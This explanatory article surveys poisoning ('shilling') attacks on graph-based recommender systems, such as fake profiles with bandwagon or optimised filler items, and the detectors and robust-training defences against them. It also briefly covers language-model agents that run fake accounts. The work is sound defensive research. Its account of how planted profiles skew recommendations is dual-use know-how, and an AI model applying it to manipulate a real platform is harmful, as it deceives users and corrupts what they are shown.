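# Graph neural network defences against manipulated recommender systems, and whether they work when the agents are language models

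## How fake users distort a recommender built on a graph

A recommender system picks a short list of items, such as films, products or apps, for each user from a large stock. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of all users, assuming that people with similar histories have similar tastes. The method uses records of who rated, clicked or bought what, and needs no description of the items. On an open platform, anyone who can register an account can add to those records.

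A seller can register a batch of accounts and have them rate the seller's own product highly, so that the recommender learns from the fake ratings. Researchers call this a shilling attack. It is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. In an early study, *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) distinguished attacks that "push" an item towards more users from attacks that "nuke" it. They also noted that an attacker might want to spoil the recommendations generally, so that people stop trusting the site.

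How fake users distort recommendations depends on the kind of system. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, distinguishes memory-based collaborative filtering, which searches the records for the users most like the target user, from model-based filtering, which recommends from a model fitted to the records. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) gives an example of an attack on a memory-based system. Alice has rated some books from 1 to 5. The genuine user whose ratings best match hers gave a certain book a 2, so the system predicts that she will dislike it. Eve, who wants to sell that book, creates three fake profiles that rate it highly. One of them matches Alice's ratings more closely than any genuine profile does, so her predicted rating for the book rises from 2 to 5.

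### The user-item graph and LightGCN

A model-based system represents every user and item by an embedding, a vector of numbers learned from the records. It scores each user-item pair by the inner product of the two vectors and ranks the items in each user's list from highest score to lowest, so Eve has no single nearest neighbour to impersonate.

Graph-based models add structure to this. They treat the records as a user-item graph, in which the nodes are users and items, and an edge joins a user to each item that the user has interacted with. The graph is bipartite: no edge joins two users or two items. A graph neural network (GNN) then recomputes each node's embedding by combining the embeddings of its neighbours, a step called aggregation, and repeats this over several rounds, or layers. He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, stripped the procedure down to almost nothing else, which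 makes their model a convenient place to see what a fake user does. For an item *i*, one layer of LightGCN computes

$$\mathbf{e}_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_{u \in N_i} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_i|}\sqrt{|N_u|}}\;\mathbf{e}_u^{(k)}$$

where $N_i$ is the set of users joined to the item and $N_u$ the set of items joined to user *u*. Every neighbour sends its current embedding, and the model divides that message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges). The same rule with the roles exchanged updates the users. After *K* layers the model averages the *K* + 1 versions of each embedding, including the starting one, and takes inner products as before.

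Nothing in the aggregation step is learned. The only trained numbers are the starting embeddings, and training adjusts them to lower a ranking loss, which He and colleagues took from earlier work on Bayesian personalised ranking:

$$\ell(u, i, j) = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,s_{uj} - s_{ui}}\right)$$

Here $s_{ui}$ is the score of item *i* for user *u*, and the formula compares an item *i* from the user's record with an item *j* outside it. The full loss adds up all such comparisons, plus a penalty that keeps the starting embeddings small. The loss falls when items the user has interacted with score higher than items the user has not. Like a genuine edge, a planted edge therefore carries messages during aggregation and counts in the loss as a preference for the model to satisfy.

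He and colleagues compared LightGCN with its more complex predecessor, NGCF, on three datasets and found that the simplification improved accuracy by about 16% on average, in relative terms. Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici (2023), in *LightGCN: Evaluated and Enhanced*, later reproduced these findings and tested the model on five datasets.

### What a fake profile contains

Fake accounts rate other items besides the product they promote, because an account that rated only that product would stand out and, in a nearest-neighbour system, would resemble no real user. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a fake profile into the target item, which gets the rating the attacker wants; selected items, chosen for a purpose such as their popularity; and filler items, which pad out the profile and may differ between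 fake accounts. Many authors use "filler" for everything except the target.

The textbook attacks differ in how they fill these slots. The random attack, which goes back to Lam and Riedl, gives the other items random ratings centred on the system-wide average rating. The attacker needs to know very little, but Mobasher and colleagues judged the attack not particularly effective. The average attack centres each rating on that item's own mean instead, which requires more knowledge and works better against user-based systems. The bandwagon attack exploits the fact that a few best-sellers collect a large share of all ratings. Its profiles give top marks to the target and some of those best-sellers, and random ratings to the rest, so that each fake account has something in common with many genuine users. The attacker can find out what is popular without access to the platform's data.

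### Why obscure items are easy to move

If four fake users interact with a little-known item that has one genuine user, and all five accounts have the same degree, their messages have the same divisor and the fakes supply 4/5 of the item's incoming weight. If the same four accounts interact with a popular item that has 100 genuine users, again of equal degree, they supply only 4/104 of the weight, or about 4%, because the additional genuine neighbours dilute their influence. Lam and Riedl had already hypothesised that items with fewer ratings would be easier to manipulate in older algorithms, and LightGCN's rule gives a reason to expect the same of GNNs.

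The example assumed that all users have equal degree. Relaxing that assumption tends to help the attacker, because the divisor contains the sender's degree, so an account with few interactions sends a heavier message per edge than an account with many. A message from a fake user with ten interactions has three times the weight of one from a genuine user with ninety. At that ratio, the four fakes in the example would supply 12/13 of the weight at the obscure item and 12/112, nearly 11%, at the popular one.

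Gowalla, one of the datasets that He and colleagues used, has 29,858 users and 40,981 items, with an average of about 25 interactions per item. An injection rate of 1% (fake users as a percentage of genuine ones) adds roughly 300 fakes. If they all interact with one average item and have ordinary degrees, they supply over 90% of its incoming weight. In their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) remark that researchers often grant the attacker this budget and that it would be expensive in practice.

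These fractions measure the weight of the messages. They don't measure how far the item's final embedding moves, because the item's starting embedding stays in the average and messages that point in different directions partly cancel.

So far the fakes have altered only the target. To change what a genuine user sees, their influence has to travel further, and a second layer of aggregation gives it a path. After two layers, a user's embedding contains the starting embeddings of other users who share items with them. He and colleagues worked out how strongly a user *v* acts on a user *u* in this way:

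$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_v|}} \sum_{i \in N_u \cap N_v} \frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

The effect grows with the number of shared items, and it is larger when those items are unpopular and when *v* is not very active. This is sensible for genuine users, since sharing an obscure item is better evidence of similar taste than sharing a best-seller, but the same rule applies to fakes. If a genuine user and a fake have ten interactions each and share one item with five users, the coefficient is 0.02; if the shared item has 100 users, it is 0.001. A bandwagon profile therefore has a weak effect on many users, while a profile built on obscure items would have a strong effect on a few.

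The same formula applies to items, with the roles exchanged, which lets filler and selected items connect the target to genuine users. Suppose a genuine user has interacted with a filler item but not with the target. One layer puts part of the filler item's starting embedding into the user's embedding. Two layers also put part of it into the target's embedding, through the fake account that interacted with both items. The user's and target's embeddings now share a component, which raises their inner product and moves the target up that user's list. A third layer carries the target's own starting embedding to the user along the same chain. He and colleagues found that three layers give satisfactory accuracy in most cases, so the model normally uses chains of this length. Using fewer layers would shorten the attacker's reach, but He and colleagues also found that accuracy generally improved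 as they added layers, with the largest gain from the first.

### An early optimised attack on a graph-based recommender

The textbook attacks are not tailored to a particular algorithm. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) studied what an attacker could gain by designing the fake profiles for the graph. They attacked a recommender that used a random walk with restarts rather than a GNN. The walk starts at a user, and at each step it either jumps back to that user, with a fixed probability, or follows an edge chosen in proportion to its rating. The items it visits most often become the recommendations. A fake account still does harm by the route already described, from a genuine user to a shared item, then to the fake account, and from there to the target.

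Fang and colleagues treated the choice of filler items as an optimisation problem. They sought to maximise the target's hit rate, the share of genuine users whose recommendation list contains the target, with limits on the number of fake accounts and the number of items each could rate. The exact problem is intractable, so they solved an approximation, one fake account at a time. They tested the attack on two public datasets, MovieLens 100K (943 users and 100,000 ratings) and Amazon Instant Video (5,073 users and 48,843 ratings). The table gives the hit rate in lists of ten, averaged over ten unpopular targets, meaning items with at most five genuine ratings.

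| Attack | Video, 1% fakes | Video, 5% fakes | MovieLens, 1% fakes | MovieLens, 5% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 3.2% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bandwagon variant | 3.1% | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised | 5.8% | 28.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Fang and colleagues' headline result is that 1% fake users made an unpopular item appear in about 580 times as many recommendation lists on the Video data, up from 0.01% of lists to 5.8%. Most of that increase does not come from the optimisation, since the random attack alone reaches 3.2%. With 5% fake users, the two attacks differ little. The optimisation matters more on MovieLens, where the random attack achieves nothing for unpopular targets, but the optimised attack with 1% fake users still reaches only about four of the 943 genuine users.

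Comparing the datasets is more informative than comparing the attacks. Fang and colleagues suspected that sparse data are easier to attack, and the averages fit the dilution argument. A MovieLens film has about 59 ratings on average, and a Video item has between four and five. On the Video data, 1% of fakes is about 50 accounts targeting an item that at most five genuine people have rated. The bandwagon row is a weak test of the textbook attack. With ten filler items, the version tested had only one selected item per profile, picked for its high average rating rather than for the number of people who had rated it.

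Fang and colleagues also fed the same fake profiles to a recommender based on matrix factorisation, which learns embeddings without aggregating over neighbours. With 1% fakes on the Video data, the hit rate for randomly chosen targets rose from 0.01% to about 41%, with almost no difference between optimised and random profiles. Optimising the profiles for a particular algorithm helped only when the recommender used that algorithm. On sparse data, the matrix factorisation model fared far worse than the graph-based one, so the vulnerability should not be attributed to the use of graphs. Later work has studied recommenders built on GNNs, and Wang and colleagues list several attacks designed for them.

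### Measuring the harm and the detector

The usual measure of a push attack's success is the hit rate, which many papers write as HR@N for lists of *N* items. An older alternative is the prediction shift, the average change in the target's predicted rating. A large shift may still leave the item outside everybody's list. As Lam and Riedl put it, a user who reads only the top ten is unaffected by what happens to the 500th item. Hit rates should be read in absolute terms as well as in multiples, because an unpopular item starts near zero and almost any increase looks enormous as a ratio.

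Other metrics measure whether genuine users still get good recommendations. Researchers hide some of each user's interactions during training and check whether the model recommends those items. Recall@20 is the share of the hidden items that appear in the top 20 recommendations. NDCG@20 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on where they appear. A hidden item at rank *m* adds 1/log₂(*m* + 1), so rank 1 adds 1, rank 3 adds a half and rank 7 adds a third, and the total is divided by the highest total possible. An attack on one item may barely change these scores, as Lam and Riedl hypothesised about the accuracy measures of their day. If so, an operator who monitors only overall quality could miss a successful attack. A defence can also lower the scores, even when nobody is attacking, if it discards genuine interactions or gives them less weight.

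Detectors need their own figures. The detection rate is the share of fake users that a detector flags, and papers often call it recall, which invites confusion with the measure above. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine users that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged users who really are fake, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Precision follows from the other quantities. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *s* for the share of fakes among all accounts,

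$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,s}{d\,s + f\,(1 - s)}$$

The share *s* strongly affects the result of this formula, as a detector built by Fang and colleagues shows. It classified users by features of their ratings, such as how far they departed from each item's average, after training on 150 genuine users and 150 fakes generated by the same attack it was tested on. Against the optimised attack on MovieLens, with about 1% of accounts fake, it caught 61% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.7% of genuine users. Because fakes were so rare, its precision was only 11%, with about 45 genuine users flagged and about six fakes caught. If half the accounts in the test had been fake, the same two rates would have given a precision of 93%, and F1 would have risen from 0.19 to 0.74. A precision or F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of fakes in the test data, and scores from tests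 with different shares are not comparable.

Removing the flagged accounts reduced the harm. On the Video data with 3% fakes, the optimised attack's hit rate for randomly chosen targets fell from 18.3% to 10.3%, which is still more than fifty times the rate without an attack. The detector had missed a third of the fakes, even though it was trained on examples of the same attack.

### Where a defence can act

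Wang and colleagues sort defences by when they intervene. Filtering, which Fang and colleagues used, removes suspected fake accounts or interactions before training. Robust training keeps all the records but limits the influence of suspect ones while the model learns, for instance by giving them less weight in the loss. The aggregation step of a GNN is another natural place to limit their influence, since four fakes among five neighbours carry 4/5 of the weight there. A different approach is to provide a certificate, which is a proof that an output, such as a user's recommendation list, cannot change by more than a stated amount if the attacker adds at most a stated number of users or edges. A certificate holds for every attack within that budget, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that the researchers tried.

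Several of the training-time methods borrow from contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same user or item, and dissimilar embeddings to different users or items. The altered versions can be made, for example, by deleting different edges from the graph. Researchers usually add this objective to a recommender's ranking loss, hoping that embeddings that change little under random deletions will also depend less on any few planted edges.

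Language models can run the fake accounts or act as the recommender's own users and items, and the relevant defences differ between the two cases. Gu and colleagues use them to run the fake accounts, with a model choosing items, assigning ratings and writing reviews. The recommender under attack is a conventional one, so the graph, the weights and all the measures above still apply. The difference is how closely a planted profile can resemble a genuine one. In a system such as AgentCF, the users and items are themselves language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and keeps a memory between them. An agent's memory is largely text, so a rule that discounts a suspect neighbour's vector cannot be applied until somebody decides what counts as a neighbour and how to turn its messages into numbers.

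## Detecting fake users: experiments with planted profiles

Platforms rarely know which of their accounts are fake, so researchers plant fake ones themselves. They take a public dataset, add profiles made by a known attack, run a detector on the mixture and count how many planted users it flags. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024), a typical case, adds random, average and bandwagon profiles to MovieLens 100K at injection rates from 5% to 25% and scores detection by F1. The filler items in each profile cover 5%, 10% or 15% of the dataset's 1,682 films.

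Researchers who plant fake profiles in a public dataset know the true label of every planted account and can change one thing at a time, such as the attack or the number of fakes. But they treat every original user as genuine, so if the dataset already contains fakes, a detector that finds them is marked as raising false alarms. They also decide in advance what a fake looks like. When a detector learns from examples, the fakes in its training and test data usually come from the same generator, so a high score shows that a known attack can be detected but is not evidence about attacks that nobody has simulated.

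The choice of score matters too. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?*, point out that because fakes are rare, a detector can reach 95% accuracy by calling every user genuine. They therefore reported results for the fake users only. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) scores one of its detectors by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine user. That figure doesn't depend on the share of fakes, but it averages over all thresholds, including some that would flag a third of the honest users. *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation* (2016) argues that false alarms probably harm a platform more than missed fakes, since honest reviewers take offence, and that detectors should therefore be judged on their performance at a low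 false-alarm rate. Its comparison with FraudEagle, an earlier graph-based detector, used randomly generated graphs of reviewers and products, so even the honest reviewers were artificial.

### Spreading suspicion from known fakes

The simplest graph-based detectors need a few accounts already identified as fake. In *Catch the Black Sheep*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2015) proposed spreading suspicion from such accounts along reviews to other users and items. They argued that earlier detectors each handled one kind of attack and could not keep up with new ones. Their method, usually called FAP, makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy. In *Autoencoder-Based Poisoning Attack Detection in Graph Recommender Systems*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhang (2025) describe FAP as a form of label propagation on the user-item graph. Ratings determine the edge weights, and the algorithm repeatedly updates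 the probability that each user and each item is spam.

A stripped-down version with equal edge weights shows how this works. Write $p$ for a node's suspicion, fix it at 1 for the known fakes, start everyone else at 0, and alternate two averages:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{u \in N_i} p_u, \qquad p_u = \frac{1}{|N_u|}\sum_{i \in N_u} p_i$$

In the earlier example, four fakes and one genuine user interacted with an obscure target item. If the platform has identified one of the fakes, the item's suspicion becomes 1/5. If every account has ten interactions and the other three fakes share only this item with the known one, each of them gets a suspicion of 0.02. A genuine user who shares only a popular filler item with the known fake gets 0.001 if that item has 100 users. This correctly ranks the fakes above that user, but the one genuine user of the target item also gets 0.02. Further rounds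 will separate that user from the fakes only if the fakes have more in common than the target item.

Propagation in this form has no training loss, and its only labels are the seeds. FAP has done badly in other researchers' tests, although this design looks well suited to unknown attacks. *RecAD* (2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, ran it against five attacks and scored genuine and fake users separately. Against AIA, Legup and WGAN, which compute their profiles by optimisation or with neural networks, FAP kept at least 99% of genuine users. Under Legup and WGAN, about 3% of the accounts it kept were fake. Against the plain random attack it kept only 30% of genuine users, so deleting the accounts it flagged would have removed most real customers. Fakes still made up nearly 13% of the accounts that remained.

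Zhou and colleagues also found that FAP performed poorly against Fang and colleagues' optimised attack and two newer attacks on graph-based recommenders. They suggest that its model of how fraud spreads is too simple for strategically designed profiles. *Collaboration Based Multi-Label Propagation for Fraud Detection* (2020) addresses a different problem, which is that one account may engage in several kinds of fraud at once, such as spam clicks, transactions and reviews.

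### Classifying users with a GNN

FAP's averaging rule is fixed. A GNN classifier learns what to pass along the edges and how to read the result. Each user node starts with some features, and after aggregation a final layer turns the user's embedding into a probability $\hat{y}_u$ that the account is fake. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy over the labelled users,

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\big[\,y_u \ln \hat{y}_u + (1-y_u)\ln(1-\hat{y}_u)\,\big]$$

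where $y_u$ is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine user, and $N$ is the number of labelled users. Unlabelled users don't enter this sum, but their features still reach labelled ones through the graph.

Several of these detectors replace the user-item graph with one that links similar users directly. In the original graph, two fake users are connected only through items, and most of a fake's filler items are connected mainly to genuine users. USGSAD, a 2025 detector that Zhou and colleagues summarise, builds a user similarity graph from the interaction records and runs a graph convolutional network (a common type of GNN) on it, without handcrafted features. CDDPA, another detector in their review, first uses singular value decomposition to compress the records into a short vector per user, then builds the user graph from those vectors. It trains one network on the probabilities that another produces,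 adds a contrastive objective, and balances the two classes to compensate for the small number of fakes.

A similarity graph helps if it connects fakes to other fakes. Suppose some feature is 1 for fakes and 0 for genuine users. A fake with nine fakes among its ten neighbours has a neighbourhood average of 0.9, while one with only two has an average of 0.2 and looks largely genuine after aggregation. A well-disguised profile will tend to have a low average, because the graph connects it to the genuine users it resembles.

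In *Anti-FakeU*, You, Li and colleagues (2023) combined a detector of this type with the recommender it protects. They attributed the weakness of GNN recommenders to neighbourhood aggregation, so they aimed both to detect malicious records and to stop their influence from propagating. They built a user-user graph to capture patterns of malicious behaviour, ran a new GNN detector on it, and trained the detector and recommender jointly, using data augmentation. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2020) had already combined recommendation and fraudster detection in GraphRfi, which they presented in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*.

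You and colleagues report that Anti-FakeU could, at its best, fully cancel the effect of popularity attacks, which are closely related to the bandwagon attack, on the target items. They also report more accurate detection of fake users on Gowalla. Their premise that GNN recommenders are more vulnerable than others seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' result for matrix factorisation, although the graph-based recommender in that comparison was not a GNN. A defence that only blocks aggregation leaves the planted edges in the ranking loss.

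All these classifiers need labels, which are available in a planted experiment because the experimenter knows which profiles are fake. Wu and colleagues name obtaining labelled data as one of the main difficulties for a detector in practice. They compared three older detectors and preferred the semi-supervised one, SemiSAD, as the best compromise between labelling cost and performance. *RecAD* tested the same detector and found it ineffective, apparently because there were too few planted fakes for it to learn from. The disagreement suggests that the ranking of detectors depends heavily on how many labelled fakes the experimenter provides. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) takes a more realistic approach by building uncertainty about the labels into the detector.

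### Groups that share unusual items

Fake accounts usually come in batches, and the accounts in a batch share at least the item they target. Group detectors look for sets of users whose overlap is hard to explain by chance. If users choose independently and half of them have interacted with a best-seller, a quarter of all pairs share it. If one user in a thousand has interacted with an obscure item, only one pair in a million shares it, and the chance that a pair shares two particular items this obscure is one in a trillion. But real users don't choose independently, and admirers of an obscure author may well share several obscure books. A group detector is therefore prone to mistake a small community of enthusiasts for a batch of fakes.

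*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning* describes a recent detector for well-concealed attacks. It first models how each user's ratings are distributed, to remove the effects of generous raters and popular items. Because genuine users vastly outnumber the fakes, it then builds a co-occurrence graph designed to suppress accidental overlaps, and screens out users with only weak links to potential attackers. The remaining stages separate static from changing user relations, discard redundant ones, and learn a boundary made of two hyperspheres.

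Other group detectors use GNNs more directly. *Detecting shilling groups in online recommender systems based on graph convolutional network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies one to whole groups. *Robust graph embedding recommendation against data poisoning attack* (2023) trains a GNN with partial labels and adversarial learning, on the grounds that earlier defences concentrated on individual accounts. SpDetector, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, extracts features from the spectrum of hypergraphs, in which a single edge can join many users. It adds two ordinary statistics, one of which is the error in predicting the user's ratings.

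Some older detectors that use no labels also rely on fake users resembling one another. One uses principal component analysis to pick out users who contribute little to the variation in the data. Zhou and colleagues note that its performance may drop if the attacker makes the accounts behave differently from one another. An attacker can vary the filler items more easily than the shared target, so fake users should be easiest to detect as a group when they promote several obscure items together, and hardest when they promote one item that is already popular.

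### AutoDAP and its four generators

Zhou and colleagues ran one of the larger planted-profile comparisons for AutoDAP, their own detector, and published it in the journal *Information* in November 2025. AutoDAP makes little use of the graph. Its input for each user is that user's row of the interaction matrix, with a 1 for every item the user has rated and a 0 for every other, plus three summary statistics. A network compresses this into 64 numbers. One branch uses them to predict whether the user is fake, and a second, trained only on genuine users, tries to rebuild the input. The idea is that fakes will be harder to rebuild. The loss combines the two tasks,

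$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{class}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{recon}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy given above with a penalty on large weights, and $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the mean squared error of the rebuilt inputs. The detector flags a user when the same weighted sum of predicted probability and rebuilding error exceeds a threshold.

The data came from MovieLens-10M, with fake users generated by four attacks on graph-based recommenders. One, OGPAttack, is by Fang and colleagues. GSPAttack uses an adversarially trained network to generate realistic profiles, AutoAttack imitates a chosen group of users, and InfoAtk tries to leave the item embeddings almost unchanged. The training set contained 200 fake users, 50 from each attack, and at most 1,000 genuine users. Zhou and colleagues then froze the model and tested it in 168 scenarios, with injection rates from 1% to 20%.

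AutoDAP, which examines users one at a time, performed best against all four attacks. InfoAtk lowered every method's scores. CDDPA, the GNN detector, which passes messages between users, had low precision against GSPAttack and AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its training objective pulls disguised accounts back among the normal ones. AutoDAP's developers ran the comparison themselves, but its advantage over CDDPA is plausible for planted profiles, since a generator may leave traces in each profile separately.

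Fake users may be identifiable partly by how many items they have rated. The three summary statistics are the mean, variance and total of the user's row. Because the entries are all 0 or 1, the mean is the total divided by the number of items, and the variance is the mean times one minus the mean, so all three encode the number of items rated. In the training data the fakes come in five sizes, from 1% to 10% of the 10,678 items, and the test adds only one new size, 1.34%, chosen to match the average genuine user. A fake of the largest size has rated about 1,068 films, more than seven times the average. If the generators fill profiles to exactly the stated size, the count alone reveals a good deal about which users are fake. Removing the three statistics made little difference against AutoAttack, but the network may still be using the count, because it can add up the row itself.

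Rebuilding error is the part of AutoDAP that needs no examples of fakes, so it might help the system recognise new kinds. Zhou and colleagues varied its weight in the final decision after training. F1 stayed close to its best even when the weight was zero, and precision fell when rebuilding error dominated. On their validation data, then, the final decision relied on the classifier trained on known fakes, although the rebuilding task may have helped to shape the embeddings during training.

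### Hiding neighbours and watching the embedding move

In *Robust Recommendation against Shilling Attacks via List Consistency and Counterfactual Neighbor Analysis*, presented at the DEIM 2026 conference, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a method meant to work without labelled fake users. They assume that a genuine user's embedding stays fairly stable when some of the user's neighbours are removed, and they treat users whose embeddings move a lot as suspicious. Their system, ConsisRec, re-ranks the output of an existing recommender.

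ConsisRec takes the 40 items that the base recommender ranks highest for each user and builds a new graph with an edge from the user to each of them. It computes embeddings on this graph much as LightGCN does, then hides a random 30% of the edges and computes them again. After three such trials it averages the distances:

$$\Delta_u = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\lVert \mathbf{e}_u - \mathbf{e}_{u,s}\rVert_2$$

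Here $\mathbf{e}_{u,s}$ is the user's embedding in trial *s*. At each update, the user's risk score $r_u$ becomes 90% of its old value plus 10% of $\Delta_u$. During aggregation, ConsisRec multiplies each message from the user by $1 - \sigma(0.7\,r_u)$, where σ is the logistic function, so riskier users have less influence. It never removes an account. Items get risk scores in the same way. The model trains on the usual ranking loss.

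Because every user has exactly 40 edges in the new graph, the method doesn't penalise people just for having a short history. But it does change the recommender even when there is no attack. The distance is not divided by the embedding's length, so users with long embeddings tend to score as riskier whether or not they are fake. And since σ(0) is a half and the risk is never negative, no message keeps more than half its weight. Even if the risk were zero everywhere, the third layer would count for only an eighth of what it does in LightGCN.

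Mo and colleagues tested ConsisRec on MovieLens 1M, which has 6,040 users, with LightGCN as the base model. Following the default in *Anti-FakeU*, they added 1% fake users, about 60 accounts, which used the random attack to promote five unpopular items. Recall@20 was 0.2563 without the attack, 0.2545 with it, and 0.2617 with both the attack and ConsisRec. NDCG@20 was 0.1996, 0.1992 and 0.2043 in the same three conditions.

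The attack had lowered recall by only 0.0018, and ConsisRec raised it by 0.0072, so most of the gain can't come from undoing the damage and probably comes from better ranking in general. Running ConsisRec on clean data would have separated the two effects, but Mo and colleagues left that for future work. They also left out the number of lists in which the target items appear, which is what the attack is meant to change. They report no detection rate, so the experiment doesn't test their central assumption that fake users' embeddings move more than those of genuine users. They fairly criticise the alternative, Anti-FakeU, for lowering recommendation accuracy in its own published results.

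### Attacks absent from training

A straightforward way to test a detector on an unfamiliar attack is to leave one family of attacks out of training, for example by training on three generators and testing on the fourth. Zhou and colleagues had four generators but used all of them in the training, validation and test sets. They also drew five fresh test sets for each scenario, and recall was 1.00 at every injection rate from 1% to 20%, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky draw. But these test sets came from the same generators as the training data, so they don't show whether the detector would catch an unfamiliar attack.

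In the closest test to an unseen attack, AutoDAP was trained on MovieLens and then applied, without retraining, to Amazon data that contains identified real attackers. Recall fell to 0.314, precision to 0.306 and F1 to 0.310, whereas a version trained on Amazon data had scored above 0.9 on all three. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of a new attack, because the products, genuine users and rating habits also changed. AutoDAP also has one input for each MovieLens film, and Amazon's products have no counterparts among those films, so only the interaction count keeps its meaning. A precision of 0.306 may be no better than chance, since flagging users at random gives a precision equal to the share of fakes in the test.

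Every attack is unfamiliar to a detector trained without labelled fakes. Wu and colleagues compared three detectors and found the unsupervised one less effective than the two that learned from labels. They also found that attacks generated by neural networks, including their own, escaped all three more often than handcrafted attacks did. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, noting that attacks that follow a fixed procedure become detectable once someone works out the pattern. Accounts run by language models follow no such procedure, and *TH-GNN* (2026) proposes a detector specifically for them.

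## Weakening suspect interactions during training

A detector that deletes suspect accounts will sometimes delete honest ones. Another group of defences keeps every account in the training data and gives each one a trust weight between 0 and 1, which scales its influence on the model. An honest user who is wrongly suspected then loses some influence instead of their whole record.

Take again the obscure item with one genuine user and four fakes, all of equal degree. Without trust weights, the fakes supply 80% of the item's incoming weight. If a defence multiplies each fake's message by 0.1 and leaves the genuine user's message alone, the fakes supply 0.4 out of 1.4, or 29%. If it gives the genuine user 0.1 as well, they supply 0.4 out of 0.5, which is 80% again. In general, with $F$ fakes of trust $t_F$ and $G$ genuine users of trust $t_G$,

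$$\text{fake share} = \frac{F\,t_F}{F\,t_F + G\,t_G}$$

Only the ratio of the two trust weights affects the fakes' share, so the weights help only if they separate the two groups. A mistake about a single account also has a large effect when an item has few neighbours. If the defence misses one of the four fakes and leaves it at full weight, the fakes' share rises from 29% to 57%. At a popular item with 100 genuine users, the fakes' share was only 4% before any weighting, so a few wrong weights hardly matter.

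A defence can reduce a suspect account's weight in the messages passed between nodes or in the training loss. If it does so in only one, the account still has its full effect through the other.

### GraphRfi: weighting the loss

GraphRfi, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the SIGIR conference in 2020, applies the weights to the loss. It trains a recommender and a fraud classifier together, and each provides an input to the other.

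GraphRfi's recommender predicts star ratings. Each user's starting embedding is a list of behavioural statistics, such as how many products the user has rated, how varied the ratings are, and how many readers found the reviews helpful. Item embeddings start out random. For each rating, a small neural network combines the item's embedding with a learned embedding for the number of stars, and sends the result to the user as a message. The user's new embedding is a weighted sum of these messages, passed through one more layer. GraphRfi learns the weights, whereas LightGCN fixes them by degree. Items collect messages from users in the same way. The model does only one round of this, so it doesn't use longer chains of users and items. A final network turns the two embeddings into a predicted rating $\hat r_{ui}$.

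The classifier receives the user's new embedding and one more number, the recommender's mean squared error on that user's own ratings:

$$\text{error}_u = \frac{1}{|N_u|}\sum_{i \in N_u}(r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2$$

Zhang and colleagues include the error in predicting a user's ratings as an input to the classifier because they expect genuine users to be more predictable than fraudsters. The classifier is a neural random forest of five decision trees, each of depth three. Each branch sends a user left or right with some probability, whereas an ordinary decision tree picks one side. The user therefore reaches every leaf with some probability, and each leaf holds its own estimate of how likely such a user is to be fake. The forest averages these estimates over leaves and trees to get $\hat y_u$, the probability that the user is fake. Because the branches are probabilistic, the forest is differentiable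 and can train jointly with the recommender.

That probability then returns to the recommender as a weight on the user's ratings:

$$L = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,i) \in E}(1-\hat y_u)\,(\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui})^2 \;+\; \lambda\,L_{\text{class}}$$

where $E$ is the set of ratings, $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy over labelled users, and λ = 5 worked best. If the forest thinks a user is 90% likely to be fake, errors on that user's ratings count for a tenth of their normal value. The messages don't shrink by the same factor. Training may teach the recommender to pay less attention to some neighbours, but nothing ties that attention to $\hat y_u$.

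The model can also lower the loss without predicting ratings any better, by classifying users whose ratings it predicts badly as fake. For labelled genuine users, the cross-entropy term counteracts this. By a rough calculation, with λ = 5 and an average number of ratings, it keeps a user's weight at 1 unless the mean squared error exceeds 5, which is an error of more than two stars. Unlabelled users have no such protection, and neither term of the loss distinguishes an unpredictable fake from an honest person with unusual tastes.

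Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on two review datasets in which 30% of users carry a fraud label, a far higher share than in most experiments that plant fake users. They first trained on genuine ratings alone, then added the fraudsters in steps, and measured the error on held-out genuine ratings. On Yelp, with no fraudsters, GraphRfi's error was 0.8% lower than matrix factorisation's, the best alternative in that condition. With all the fraudsters present, it was 15.5% lower. So the defence does not appear to reduce accuracy on clean data, although GraphRfi also has a graph network and user statistics that matrix factorisation lacks, and these could account for the small gain. The widening gap is better evidence that the design copes with bad ratings. The experiment does not measure how often a promoted item reaches people's recommendation lists.

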